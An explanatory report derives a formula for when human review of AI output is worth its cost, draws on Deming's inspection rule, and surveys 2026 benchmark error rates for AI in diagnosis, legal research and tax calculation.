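# The net value of human review as AI error rates fall

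## What is a review of AI output, and why might it stop paying?

Human review of AI output means that a person examines what an AI system has produced, such as a legal brief, a diagnosis or a financial analysis, before anyone uses it. The reviewer may accept the output, change it or reject it. A paper on AI in policing, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), describes this as the safeguard people most often propose for AI in high-stakes work. Reviewers spend time on every output they check, even the correct ones, and they make mistakes of their own, some of which introduce errors into correct work. Whether review is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the AI errs, how often reviewers fix its errors, and how often they spoil its correct answers.

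### From draft to decision

On April 9, 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Lawyers had used AI in preparing it. The firm's manual told them to check every AI answer and case citation independently, and the firm also had a general procedure for reviewing citations. Nine days later, Andrew Dietderich, a lawyer at the firm, told the judge in a letter (*In re Prince Global Holdings Limited*, 2026) that the motion contained AI "hallucinations", by which he meant invented citations, misquotations and non-existent sources. He wrote that the firm's lawyers had not followed its AI policy, and that the citation review had missed both the AI's inaccurate citations and some other errors that appeared to be human.

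Sullivan & Cromwell made the changes only after another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, revealed the problem. A working review would have led to the same changes before filing. For instance, Sullivan & Cromwell corrected the volume, page and year of one bankruptcy decision and replaced language that the motion had attributed to others. Dietderich did not state how much of the motion an AI tool had written.

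The medical case comes from an experiment in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). An AI system built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash interviewed patient actors by text in 60 simulated consultations. It took each patient's history but was told not to give medical advice. It then wrote a case note with a probable diagnosis, alternatives and a treatment plan, and drafted a message to the patient. A primary care physician saw the transcript, note and message side by side, edited whatever seemed to need it, and either signed off the message or asked for a follow-up consultation instead. The physicians accepted the AI's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 consultations.

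The physicians thought that 40% of the sections needed changes of likely clinical relevance. But when independent physicians rated the diagnoses before and after editing, they found that the edits had improved diagnostic quality in four scenarios and lowered it in 13. A conscientious expert can evidently make a good draft worse, although the patients in this study were actors, the physicians were new to the tool, and the model is now old. Vedadi and colleagues think that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

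### The four results

Acceptance, change and rejection describe what the reviewer does. They do not settle whether the review helped, because that depends on whether the output was right beforehand. A review can end in four ways:

- The output was wrong and the reviewer put it right: an error caught.
- The output was wrong and is still wrong afterwards: an error missed.
- The output was right and stays right: a correct output left alone.
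- The output was right and the reviewer made it wrong: a correct output spoiled.

A wrong output counts as missed if the reviewer changes it into a different wrong output. For example, a lawyer who replaces an invented case with a real one that does not support the point has noticed a problem, but the brief is no better supported than before. Changes of style that leave a correct output correct do not spoil it and only take time.

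A mammography experiment provides counts for all four results. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, used mammograms from 220 women, among whom doctors had confirmed 95 cancers. A first reader, either a commercial AI system or one of five radiologists, marked suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then viewed the marked images and could confirm a mark, dismiss it or add a new one. Counted by breast, this gave 1,760 double readings.

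| First reading | Right after the second reading | Wrong after the second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (446) | 213 errors caught | 233 errors missed |
| Right (1,314) | 1,246 correct readings left alone | 68 correct readings spoiled |

The second reading corrected 213 readings and made 68 wrong, so by count it did more good than harm. Most of the corrected readings, 193 of them, were false alarms that the second reader dismissed. The gain in cancers was much smaller, because second readers found 20 that the first reader had missed but dismissed 13 that the first reader had correctly marked. A review can therefore clearly reduce one kind of mistake while barely reducing another. A clinic that cares far more about missed cancers than about unnecessary recalls would judge this review mainly by the small gain in cancers found.

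### The terms

Four quantities describe a review. The first is the *error rate*, the share of AI outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them. This rate depends on what counts as one output. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which a lawyer's brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. The error rate is 23% if each citation counts as an output, but 100% if theLLM's output is the whole brief, since the only brief was unfit to file.

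The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer both notices and corrects. In the mammography experiment it was 213 out of 446, or 48%, although that figure pools AI and human first readers, and the second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong reading when it came from the AI. A reviewer can notice a problem without correcting it. For example, a radiologist may sense that something is off in an AI-written report and still correct the wrong thing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides oversight into monitoring, which it treats as a problem of detecting a signal among noise, and intervention, which takes the skill, authority and time to act.

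The share of detectable errors that get corrected is the share the AI flags multiplied by the share of those that a reviewer fixes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in the main US food assistance programme, models these two steps separately. In its standard setting, an AI system flags 80% of the errors it is able to detect, and a person corrects 80% of the real errors among those flags, so 64% of the detectable errors are corrected. The simulation also includes the cost of the time reviewers spend on corrections that fail.

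The *false override rate* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes into wrong ones. Among the mammograms it was 68 out of 1,314, or about 5%. This is much lower than the catch rate of 48%, but it applies to the correct outputs, which usually far outnumber the wrong outputs that the catch rate applies to.

The *review cost* of each output checked is the reviewer's time plus any delay. Vedadi and colleagues found that review took their physicians about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

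The catch rate has to come from cases in which a person checked the AI's output, and in many of the best-known AI failures in court, the lawyer did not. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina reprimanded a former government lawyer, Rudy Renfer, whose brief contained invented quotations and misstated holdings. Renfer testified that he had saved another document over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up, and that he had not gone back to verify the quotations. The plaintiff found them. The lawyer in the trademark case put his brief through three rounds of checking by AI but never checked the citations himself. Both cases show what unchecked AI output can do, but not how many errors a lawyer finds when he does check, which anyone deciding whether to pay for review needs to know. *READY or Not* (2026), a proposal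 for qualifying AI agents before companies deploy them, sensibly treats the success rate of review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption.

### Three arrangements that studies mix

Research on people working with AI covers at least three arrangements, and only one of them is review in the sense used so far.

In a review, a person examines the AI's output after the AI has finished it. Sullivan & Cromwell's citation check, the physicians' sign-off and the second reading of the mammograms were all reviews in this sense. In a second arrangement, the person sees the AI's advice while still deciding, as when a radiologist reads a scan with the AI's marks on the screen. In a third, the person writes down her own answer before seeing the AI's, and may then revise it. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* gives the terms radiologists use,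 in which the AI is the "first reader" in a review, the "concurrent reader" in the second arrangement and the "second reader" in the third. These terms can mislead, because the second reader in the mammography experiment was a person.

Results from one of these arrangements are a poor guide to another, partly because the same percentage can measure opposite things. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system called PULSE on 82 difficult hormone-disorder cases. In one part of the study, five junior specialists made their own diagnoses, then saw PULSE's output and diagnosed again. Depending on the specialist, 35% to 47% of the diagnoses that were wrong at first were right on the second attempt. This percentage measures how often doctors corrected their own errors after seeing the AI's output, whereas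 a catch rate, such as the 48% from the mammograms, measures how often doctors catch the AI's errors. The specialists also sometimes adopted PULSE's wrong suggestions.

The yardstick differs too. Studies of AI advice usually ask whether a person with AI does better than the same person without it. For someone wondering whether to keep a reviewer, the comparison that counts is with the AI's output as it stood before the review. PULSE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 57% of the cases and the junior specialists' in 35%. A specialist who rose from 35% to 50% with PULSE's help would have gained a great deal from the AI and would still have done worse than PULSE working unaided. (Whether AI should ever work unaided in medicine is a matter of live dispute.)

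In a review, the AI's output stands unless the reviewer acts against it, so inattention lets errors through. If a doctor has already committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output, her own answer stands by default, and she ignores the AI if she is inattentive. She has also already spent the time needed for a complete diagnosis, so any time saved has to come from somewhere else.

Some of the evidence does carry over, because all three arrangements test whether people can recognise a wrong answer from an AI and how much weight they give the AI's answer against their own opinion. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the economist Alex Moehring describes a study of hundreds of radiologists who did about as well with an AI tool as without it, although the AI alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them. They shifted towards the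 AI's prediction, but not far enough, and did not account for the fact that they and the AI were often looking at the same information. A reviewer of finished reports could easily have the same habits, but Moehring's comparison cannot show how many reports she would correct or spoil as a result.

### Why a better AI can make review worth less

Suppose that the first readings in the mammography experiment had been wrong 5% of the time instead of 25%, and that the second readers had still corrected 48% of the wrong readings and spoiled 5% of the right ones. Of 1,760 readings, 88 would have been wrong, and the second readers would have corrected about 42 of them. They would also have spoiled about 87 of the 1,672 right ones. In the actual experiment, review corrected three readings for every one it spoiled. Here it would have spoiled two for every one it corrected, even before counting the radiologists'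 time. The second readers would have been just as accurate as before, but they would have had fewer errors to find and more correct readings to spoil.

This is only an illustration. It weighs all mistakes equally, and its rates come from a study with far more cancers than ordinary screening would contain. It also assumes that reviewers' behaviour stays the same, which is the assumption most open to doubt. People who learn that an AI is nearly always right may stop interfering with its correct answers, which would help, but they may also stop looking for errors. Gérard Cachon, who studies operations at the Wharton School, argues in the same discussion as Moehring that workers see little chance of finding an error once errors are rare, so employers must pay more and more to keep inspection thorough.

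A careful person can reasonably relax a check that has never found an error, as a Louisiana lawyer's letter of apology to a judge shows (LeBlanc, 2026, in *Rushing v. Turner*). LeBlanc wrote that he was wary when he began using an AI drafting tool. Each citation came with a link to its source, he checked the links often, and the citations "were always correct when I checked them". He came to rely on them, and read his drafts for grammar and organisation. Then opposing counsel pointed out a quotation that did not appear in the case he had cited. LeBlanc explained that he hadn't noticed the sentence because what it said about the law was true. He could not be sure whether the tool or his own cutting and pasting had produced the misquotation, so this is not a proven AI error.

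The time each check takes need not fall as errors become rarer. A lawyer who verifies sixty citations must open sixty cases whether fourteen of them are invented or none. Judges have so far continued to require this reading. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal judge in Brooklyn restated lawyers' duty to read the authorities they rely on. Checking analysis may take even more work. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that a reviewer can find the error in a fluent, well-organised AI analysis only by already knowing the right analysis or by working it out independently, which is most of the labour the AI was supposed to save. This is plausible for a wrong diagnosis or a mistaken valuation, but too strong as a general rule, since anyone who looks up an invented case will find that it does not exist.

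Review does not necessarily stop being worthwhile at a particular level of AI performance, because even a rare error can be ruinous. In the trademark case, the judge entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client. The value of review depends on how much harm each error does as well as how often errors occur, so it can differ between a court filing and an internal memo.

People also review AI output for reasons other than accuracy and cost. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, professional rules make a named lawyer or doctor answerable for the result, and Gaube and colleagues count judgements about justice and fairness among an overseer's tasks. These reasons can justify keeping a reviewer who catches no errors, but they have no bearing on whether review makes the output more accurate or what it costs.

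## How is the net value of a review calculated?

A review saves whatever the corrected errors would have cost. Against that stand the correct outputs that the reviewer spoils, and her time. For each output reviewed:

net value = pcL − (1 − p)fM − k

The error rate p, the catch rate c, the false override rate f and the review cost k come from the previous section. L is the loss when someone uses a wrong AI output, and M is the loss when someone uses an output that was correct until the reviewer changed it. L, M and k must be in the same unit, which is dollars here but could also be hours.

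### Term by term

The first term is the gain from review. A share p of the outputs is wrong, and the reviewer corrects a share c of those, so she corrects a share pc of all outputs, and each correction saves L. The formula leaves out the errors she misses because they do the same harm with or without review.

The second term is the damage the reviewer does to correct outputs. A share 1 − p of the outputs is right before review, she spoils a share f of those, and each spoiled output causes a loss of M. The third term, k, applies to every output she reviews, right or wrong.

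Suppose a wrong output costs $1,000, whether the AI or the reviewer made the mistake. The reviewer corrects 60% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs, and her time costs $10 per review. These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates for any profession. If the AI errs 10% of the time, then 100 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong. She corrects 60 of them, which saves $60,000. She also spoils 18 of the 900 correct outputs, which costs $18,000, and her time costs $10,000. The net value of her review is $32,000, or $32 per output.

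| AI error rate | Gain from corrected errors | Cost of spoiled outputs | Reviewer's time | Net value per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $60.00 | $18.00 | $10.00 | +$32.00 |
| 5% | $30.00 | $19.00 | $10.00 | +$1.00 |
| 1% | $6.00 | $19.80 | $10.00 | −$23.80 |

The gain falls by 90% from the top row to the bottom row, while the costs rise slightly, from $28.00 to $29.80.

### The break-even error rate

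If the AI never erred, review in this example would lose $30 per output, of which $10 is time and $20 is damage. Each percentage point of AI error then adds $6.20 to the value of review: $6.00 from errors corrected and $0.20 because there are fewer correct outputs to spoil. The loss of $30 is therefore gone once the error rate reaches 30 ÷ 6.20, or about 4.8%. Setting the net value to zero and solving for p gives the general form:

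p* = (k + fM) / (cL + fM)

Below this rate the firm does better to use the AI's output as it stands.

The formula can also be used to compare ways of improving a review. If the reviewer in the example learned to catch 90% of errors instead of 60%, the break-even rate would fall from 4.8% to 3.3%. If she still caught 60% but spoiled only 0.5% of correct outputs, it would fall to 2.5%. Training reviewers only to find more errors may therefore miss the larger improvement, at least when the AI is already fairly accurate.

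A review that costs more than cL per output ($600 in the example) loses money at any error rate, because even if every output were wrong, review would gain only cL.

### High stakes

If a wrong AI output instead costs $100,000 and everything else stays the same, the break-even error rate falls to about 0.05%, or one wrong output in 2,000. The AI's error rate would have to fall almost a hundredfold to offset the larger loss. So a firm can reasonably drop review for a task where errors cause small losses and keep it for one where they cause large losses, even if the AI errs far less often on the second task.

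This result depends on M staying at $1,000, which is realistic where an unnecessary correction does little harm. For example, a lawyer who wrongly strikes a genuine citation from a brief has usually weakened only one paragraph, though missing an invented case may lose the case for her client. But a doctor who replaces a correct diagnosis with a wrong one may do as much harm as the same wrong diagnosis from the AI. If M and L are both $100,000, the break-even rate is 3.2% rather than 0.05%. At an AI error rate of 1%, review would then lose about $1,390 per output, far more than the $23.80 it lost when the stakes were low.

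High stakes alone are therefore a weak argument for review. They make the reviewer's time unimportant, but they increase the harm from her mistakes as well as the AI's. When L and M are equal and so large that time is negligible, the break-even rate settles at f / (c + f), and raising the stakes further does not lower it. In the mammography experiment, the second readers corrected 48% of wrong readings and spoiled 5% of right ones, so their break-even rate would be about 10% if all mistakes counted equally.

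### Override precision

Some of the reviewer's changes turn a wrong output into a right one and others do the reverse. Override precision is the share of these changes that go in the right direction:

override precision = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

When L equals M and review time is not counted, a review helps only if override precision is above one half, meaning the reviewer corrects more outputs than she spoils. In the running example, override precision is 77% at an AI error rate of 10%, 61% at 5% and 23% at 1%. At 1%, she corrects 6 outputs in every 1,000 and spoils about 20.

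The cost of the reviewer's time raises the override precision she needs to break even. At an error rate of 5%, she corrects 30 outputs in 1,000 and spoils 19, for a net gain of 11 outputs, worth $11,000. Her time costs $10,000, which leaves $1,000. Breaking even here requires an override precision slightly above 60%, and hers is about 61%.

If L and M differ, the share of the reviewer's changes that must be right for review to break even, ignoring the cost of her time, is M / (L + M) instead of one half. With L at $100,000 and M at $1,000, that share is about 1%, so she could be wrong in the great majority of her changes and the review would still be worth having.

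An employer can estimate override precision without knowing p, c or f by having someone competent judge the outputs that reviewers changed. The judge decides whether each version was right without knowing which one came from the AI. In the mammography experiment, override precision was 76% for all readings but only 61% for cancers. In the experiment with AI-written consultation notes, physicians' edits improved diagnostic quality in only 24% of the scenarios where they changed it, although the raters there judged quality and not simply right or wrong. Override precision does not measure how many errors the reviewer missed.

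A reviewer can improve the results of an AI that is more accurate than she is. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and she would be right 85% of the time working alone. If she replaced every output with her own answer, accuracy would fall by ten percentage points. But if she intervenes only when she is nearly certain, she might correct 30% of the errors and make 0.5% of the correct outputs wrong. Out of 1,000 outputs, she would then correct 15 and spoil about 5, raising accuracy by about one percentage point, to 96%. Whether she helps depends on how often she is right when she overrules the AI, and her overall accuracy is a poor guide to that. If each error costs $1,000, the improvement is worth $10.25 per output, only 25 cents more than the cost of her time.

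### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories faced this problem long before there was AI work to check. W. Edwards Deming was an American statistician whose lectures to Japanese managers and engineers, from 1950 on, helped change how Japanese industry handled quality. In a chapter on incoming materials in *Calidad, Productividad y Competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, Deming (1989) asked whether a factory should test the parts it buys or send them straight to the production line.

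Deming compared the cost of inspecting a part with the cost of taking apart, repairing and retesting a finished product that failed because the part was defective. The first cost divided by the second is the break-even share of defective parts. The factory should inspect every part if the actual share is above break-even and none if it is below. The break-even rate given above reduces to this ratio, k / L, for a perfect inspector, who has a catch rate of 100% and makes no false overrides.

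The rule is "all or none" because every part has the same chance of being defective. If inspecting one part is worth the money, so is inspecting the next. Deming required the supplier's process to be in statistical control, meaning defects vary only at random around a steady average. A sample from a lot then gives no information about the rest of it, so inspecting a few parts doesn't help decide whether to inspect the others. The argument also works for an inspector who makes mistakes, provided her error rates are the same for every part. It fails when some outputs are recognisably riskier than others, because it may then be worth reviewing only those.

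SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) repeats two of Deming's examples. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit, and repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so the break-even defect rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were defective, but the company tested all 60 in each television and lost almost $18 per set by doing so. A department store could check a transaction for $0.25, while correcting a mistake later cost $500 on average, so the break-even rate was 0.05%. One transaction in 1,000 contained a mistake, which was twice that rate, so the store should have checked every transaction.

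The rule is harder to apply to a legal brief than to a television. Deming assumed that the factory tests every finished product before it leaves the plant and that a defective part always makes the product fail. The test therefore reveals every defect, and the repair records show what it cost. Opposing counsel may find an error in a brief, or nobody may ever find it, so L is partly a guess. Deming recognised a similar difficulty with what he called latent defects, such as faults in chrome plating, which may be so expensive to detect that the customer finds them months later. He preferred to improve the process so that they did not occur.

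Deming also warned against choosing "no inspection" out of ignorance. To skip inspection, a factory had to know from past records that even its worst lots would stay below the break-even rate. A wrong choice in either direction would lead to the highest total cost instead of the lowest. The same caution surely applies to an AI whose supplier can replace the model from month to month.

In 1985 Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems and inspection technology, tested the rule on several cases from manufacturing. Practice in those cases matched the rule, and full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. But Deming meant inspection to last only until the process improved enough to do without it. In several of the cases, the process had still not improved enough after a long time, and Papadakis concluded that full inspection would remain necessary indefinitely.

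Deming also objected to how people used such calculations. They identify the best policy under existing conditions, and managers tend to forget that they can change those conditions. *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (Deming, 1971) describes a plant where, by these calculations, the cheapest workload for a given reliability was 60 items per inspector per day. The plant could hardly have found enough inspectors, or room for them. The statistician suggested better supervision and some changes to the physical surroundings, and after a trial period the best workload was three times as high.

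The same could be true of reviewing AI. In the running example, review loses $23.80 per output when the AI errs 1% of the time. Suppose the firm links every claim to its source, which cuts the cost of a check from $10 to $2. Suppose it also requires reviewers to give evidence before they change anything, which cuts the share of correct outputs they spoil from 2% to 0.2%. If reviewers still catch 60% of errors, review now gains about $2 per output at the same 1% error rate.

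### Inspectors who make mistakes

Deming's basic rule does not account for inspectors who miss defects or reject good parts, although he dealt separately with cheap tests that do both. According to Lean Journey's *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate*, a blog post on manufacturing, the quality expert Joseph Juran found that inspecting every item catches about 87% of defects. Juran's measure is the number of defects an inspector reports, minus the number of good units she rejects by mistake, divided by the total number of defects present.

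This amounts to a detection rate, which ignores how many good units the inspector rejects. An inspector who rejects 50 units, 10 of them good, and misses 6 defects scores 87%. She gets the same score if she rejects 500 units, 460 of them good, and misses 6 defects. She could score 100% by rejecting everything. A high detection rate alone is therefore no evidence that a review is worth having, in a factory or elsewhere.

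Later work treated both kinds of mistake together. *Effects of False and Incomplete Identification of Defective Items* examined how two-stage sampling plans perform when inspectors miss some defective items and reject some good ones. *Signal detection for human error correction in quality control* (1995) applied signal detection theory, in which an inspector reports a defect when her suspicion passes a threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more defects but also rejects more good items. An employer who tells reviewers to be stricter should therefore expect f to rise along with c.

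The rates also differ between inspectors. *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972) pointed out that the observer's name and the date can be very important data about a test. Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of errors, but one spoils 0.5% of correct outputs and the other 3.5%, for an average of 2%, as in the running example. At an AI error rate of 4%, the first reviewer gains about $9 per output and the second loses about $20. A firm that knew only the average would stop all review, when it could have kept the first reviewer.

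Rejecting a good part usually does a factory little harm, because it wastes only that part and fits another, and the finished product still works. But when a reviewer wrongly overrides an AI, a wrong answer replaces the right one and somebody acts on it. This is probably the main reason a formula for AI review needs the term in f and M, which Deming could leave out of his basic rule.

### A 2026 rule for financial documents

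Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derived a similar rule for software that reads invoices, bank statements and other financial documents. The software extracts a field, such as an amount or a date, and the question is whether a person should check it. Accepting the field without a check has an expected loss equal to the chance that it is wrong times L. Checking it costs the reviewer's time plus the chance that the field is wrong after review, again times L. Review is therefore the better choice only if

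chance that the field is correct < 1 − residual error − (review cost / L)

where the residual error is the probability that a reviewed field is still wrong. Because L, the review cost and reviewers' effectiveness vary from field to field, Lonkar concluded that a single confidence threshold for all fields is generally not the best policy.

Lonkar's rule has no separate term for false overrides. Its residual error combines the errors the reviewer missed with the ones she introduced, so in this report's notation it equals p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f. Substituting this into Lonkar's condition gives pc − (1 − p)f > k / L, which is the net value formula with M equal to L. The two methods therefore give the same answer when the two losses are equal.

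When L and M differ, the net value formula and Lonkar's rule can give opposite answers. If L is again $100,000 and M is $1,000, and the AI is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, the net value formula gives a gain from review of about $30 per output. Under Lonkar's rule, nobody should review, because the residual error with review is about 2%, twenty times the AI's own error rate. Nearly all of that 2% is spoiled outputs, which the rule prices at $100,000 each instead of $1,000.

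The combined term can also mislead because it changes as the AI improves. In the running example, the residual error is 5.8% when the AI errs 10% of the time and 2.4% when it errs 1% of the time. A firm that measured 5.8% once and kept using it would stop reviewing when the AI's error rate fell below 6.8%. The true break-even rate is 4.8%, and at an error rate of 6% review would still gain about $7 per output.

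Lonkar acknowledges that a practical model may have to allow for errors introduced during review, and lists the rate at which reviewers wrongly change correct outputs among the things to measure. A more general version of the paper's objective uses the loss after review instead of an error probability, and could assign a separate loss to correct outputs that reviewers spoil. The paper is theoretical and contains no measurements of real reviewers, so a firm would have to find its own values for every term.

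### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every wrong output as equally harmful. Lonkar objects to the usual accuracy scores for document software for the same reason, because a wrong letter in a paragraph of narrative is not comparable to reading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00. The importance of a field can also depend on its use. A date can be minor when it helps someone search an archive but critical when it sets a filing deadline.

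Using an average for L solves this only if reviewers catch cheap and expensive errors equally often. Suppose that of every 100 AI errors, 90 cost $100 and 10 cost $9,100. The average is $1,000, as in the running example. A reviewer who catches 60 of the cheap errors and none of the expensive ones still has a 60% catch rate, but she prevents only 6% of the loss. At an AI error rate of 10%, review would then lose $22 per output instead of gaining $32. The catch rate should therefore be weighted by cost wherever reviewers catch cheap errors more easily than expensive ones.

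A reviewer's errors can also be correlated with the AI's. If both find the same cases difficult, the reviewer is least reliable on the cases the AI gets wrong. Someone who would get 85% of cases right on her own might catch only 30% of the AI's errors, so her general accuracy is no substitute for a measured catch rate. Agreement between two reviewers is not conclusive either. Deming observed that two inspectors may agree only because one of them is afraid or feels incompetent.

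The AI's errors can also be correlated with each other. If it misreads one supplier's invoice template, it may get every invoice from that supplier wrong. A reviewer who notices the first mistake can have the whole batch corrected, which is worth much more than the formula allows for a single catch. Correlated errors also violate the assumption behind Deming's all-or-none rule that a sample carries no information about the rest, so checking a few invoices from each supplier could be better than checking all or none.

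Lastly, the formula holds c, f and k fixed while p changes. In practice, a reviewer who spends less time will probably catch fewer errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models the chance of catching an error as rising with the minutes spent looking for it, so that k cannot fall without lowering c. If reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, the value of review falls faster than the table shows, other things being equal.

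## How often does AI err on professional work today?

To use the net value formula, an employer first needs the AI's error rate, which varies widely across published tests. In two medical tests from September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got 9% and 26% of diagnoses wrong. The main tests in law and finance used older models.

### Diagnosis and treatment plans

*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 clinician-written cases. Each model had 32 turns to question a patient played by another AI model, order tests and record a diagnosis. A diagnosis counted as right if it matched the clinicians' own or an alternative they accepted. Claude Opus 5 and the newer Opus 5.5 each got 9.3% of diagnoses wrong, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 12.6% wrong. The main results don't compare the models with physicians.

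*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared eight doctors in Poland, four general-purpose models and a medical product called Doctorina. Each questioned simulated patients in Polish, using 150 fictional primary-care cases. Each case had a reference diagnosis and a list of reasonable alternatives. Physician reviewers rated the treatment plans from excellent to very poor.

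| | First diagnosis wrong | Wrong even if listed alternatives count as right | Treatment plan poor or very poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 18.0% | 2.7% | 7.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 21.3% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0% | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.3% | 18.0% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.3% | 21.3% | 20.7% |
| Physicians | 43.0% | 15.0% | 26.3% |

Claude Opus 5's error rate is 26%, 10% or 5%, depending on what counts as an error. The physicians did worst on first diagnoses and treatment plans, but better than two of the models when alternatives also counted. Several authors work for the company behind Doctorina, and the reviewers rated the general-purpose models in a separate batch from the physicians, so small differences in the table mean little.

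A correct diagnosis did not guarantee a good plan. In 23 cases, Doctorina made the right diagnosis but was rated below "good" for its tests or treatment. In 14 others, it made the wrong diagnosis but was rated good for both. A reviewer who checked only the diagnosis would have approved the 23 weaker plans and might have rejected the 14 good ones.

Both tests used invented patients. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) used the records of 76 real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Two experienced physicians and OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, read the same records at three stages of each patient's stay and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. According to the study's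 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the graders had also established each patient's final diagnosis from the full record, including follow-up visits.

On arrival, when the records contained least, o1's list lacked the right diagnosis or anything very close to it in 33% of cases, compared with 45% and 50% for the two physicians' lists. By admission to a ward or intensive care, the rates were 18% for o1 and 21% and 30% for the physicians. The graders initially gave the same score only 54% of the time, so these percentages are less exact than they look. Gustavo Carneiro, who studies medical AI at the University of Surrey, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to write second opinions, not to make decisions in real time or manage patients.

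The same paper reports a much larger gap in treatment planning. On five written cases, an early version of o1 earned a median of 89% of the available points, against 34% for physicians who had answered the same cases in an earlier study. Neither figure can be turned into an error rate. Points came from a list of expected elements, so a long answer may have scored better than an equally sound short one. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a published criticism by allenlimd, argues that the gap "cannot be cleanly attributed to model superiority over physicians".

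### Legal research

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compares four AI products with practising lawyers on 200 research questions about US law. Law firms supplied the questions and the reference answers. In July 2025, Vals, an AI evaluation company, collected answers from ChatGPT and three specialist legal products: Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. The lawyers could use any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded all the answers without knowing their source.

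The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Accuracy made up half of the score, and ChatGPT and the average legal product both scored 80% on it. That figure doesn't give the share of wrong answers, because graders awarded up to three points for accuracy and gave two to an answer that reached the right conclusion despite minor errors or omissions. A score of 80% could mean that a fifth of the answers earned no points and the rest earned full points, or that every answer reached the right conclusion and 60% contained a minor fault. The lawyers received fewer zeros than the AI products, so they may have been completely wrong less often and lost points because their answers were shorter.

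Critics mostly objected to the choice of products. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. Kahn (2025), in *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?*, listed Harvey, Legora, CoCounsel and LexisNexis Protégé among the missing products and said ChatGPT was the only leading general-purpose model tested. Harvey and CoCounsel had taken part in an earlier Vals report on other legal tasks, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Vals allowed vendors to withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took the test and then kept its results private. If vendors withdraw when they do badly, the published scores overstate how well legal AI performs in general. The scores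 also describe products as they were more than a year ago.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) reports a smaller test of somewhat newer systems. In early 2026, the researchers put 60 questions on Indian contract law to three consumer products and marked each answer right or wrong against reference answers based on Indian statutes and case law. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, got 12% wrong, Perplexity 23% and Meta AI 32%. The researchers did not test lawyers.

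### Finance

The evidence for finance is thinner. *Solving Versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) tested six models on 91 short descriptions of US taxpayers, asking how much tax each taxpayer owed. The reference answers came from applying the statute. GPT-5 mini was off by more than 10% in only 3% of cases, but by more than 1% in 12%. A taxpayer would presumably care about the second figure. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered without reasoning step by step, were off by more than 10% in most cases. None of the six is among the newest models, and the test has no human score for comparison.

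Calculating tax from a paragraph of facts is also a poor proxy for valuing a company or reading a stack of invoices. The earlier Vals report covered extracting data from documents and doing research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings, but it dates from February 2025. A firm that wants an error rate for current models on this kind of work will probably have to measure it itself.

### From errors per claim to errors per document

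A brief with many citations is much more likely to contain an error than any one of its citations is to be wrong. If each of n citations is wrong with probability e, and the errors are independent, the probability that the brief contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)^n

If an AI gets 1% of citations wrong, 26% of briefs with 30 citations will contain at least one wrong citation. If it gets 0.1% wrong, 3% will. For only one brief in 100 to contain a wrong citation, the AI could get no more than about one citation in 3,000 wrong.

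Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose 100 briefs contain 3,000 citations, of which 30 are wrong. If no brief has more than one wrong citation, 30 briefs are affected. If all 30 are in a single brief because the AI invented every citation in it, only that brief is affected, although the error rate per citation is still 1%.

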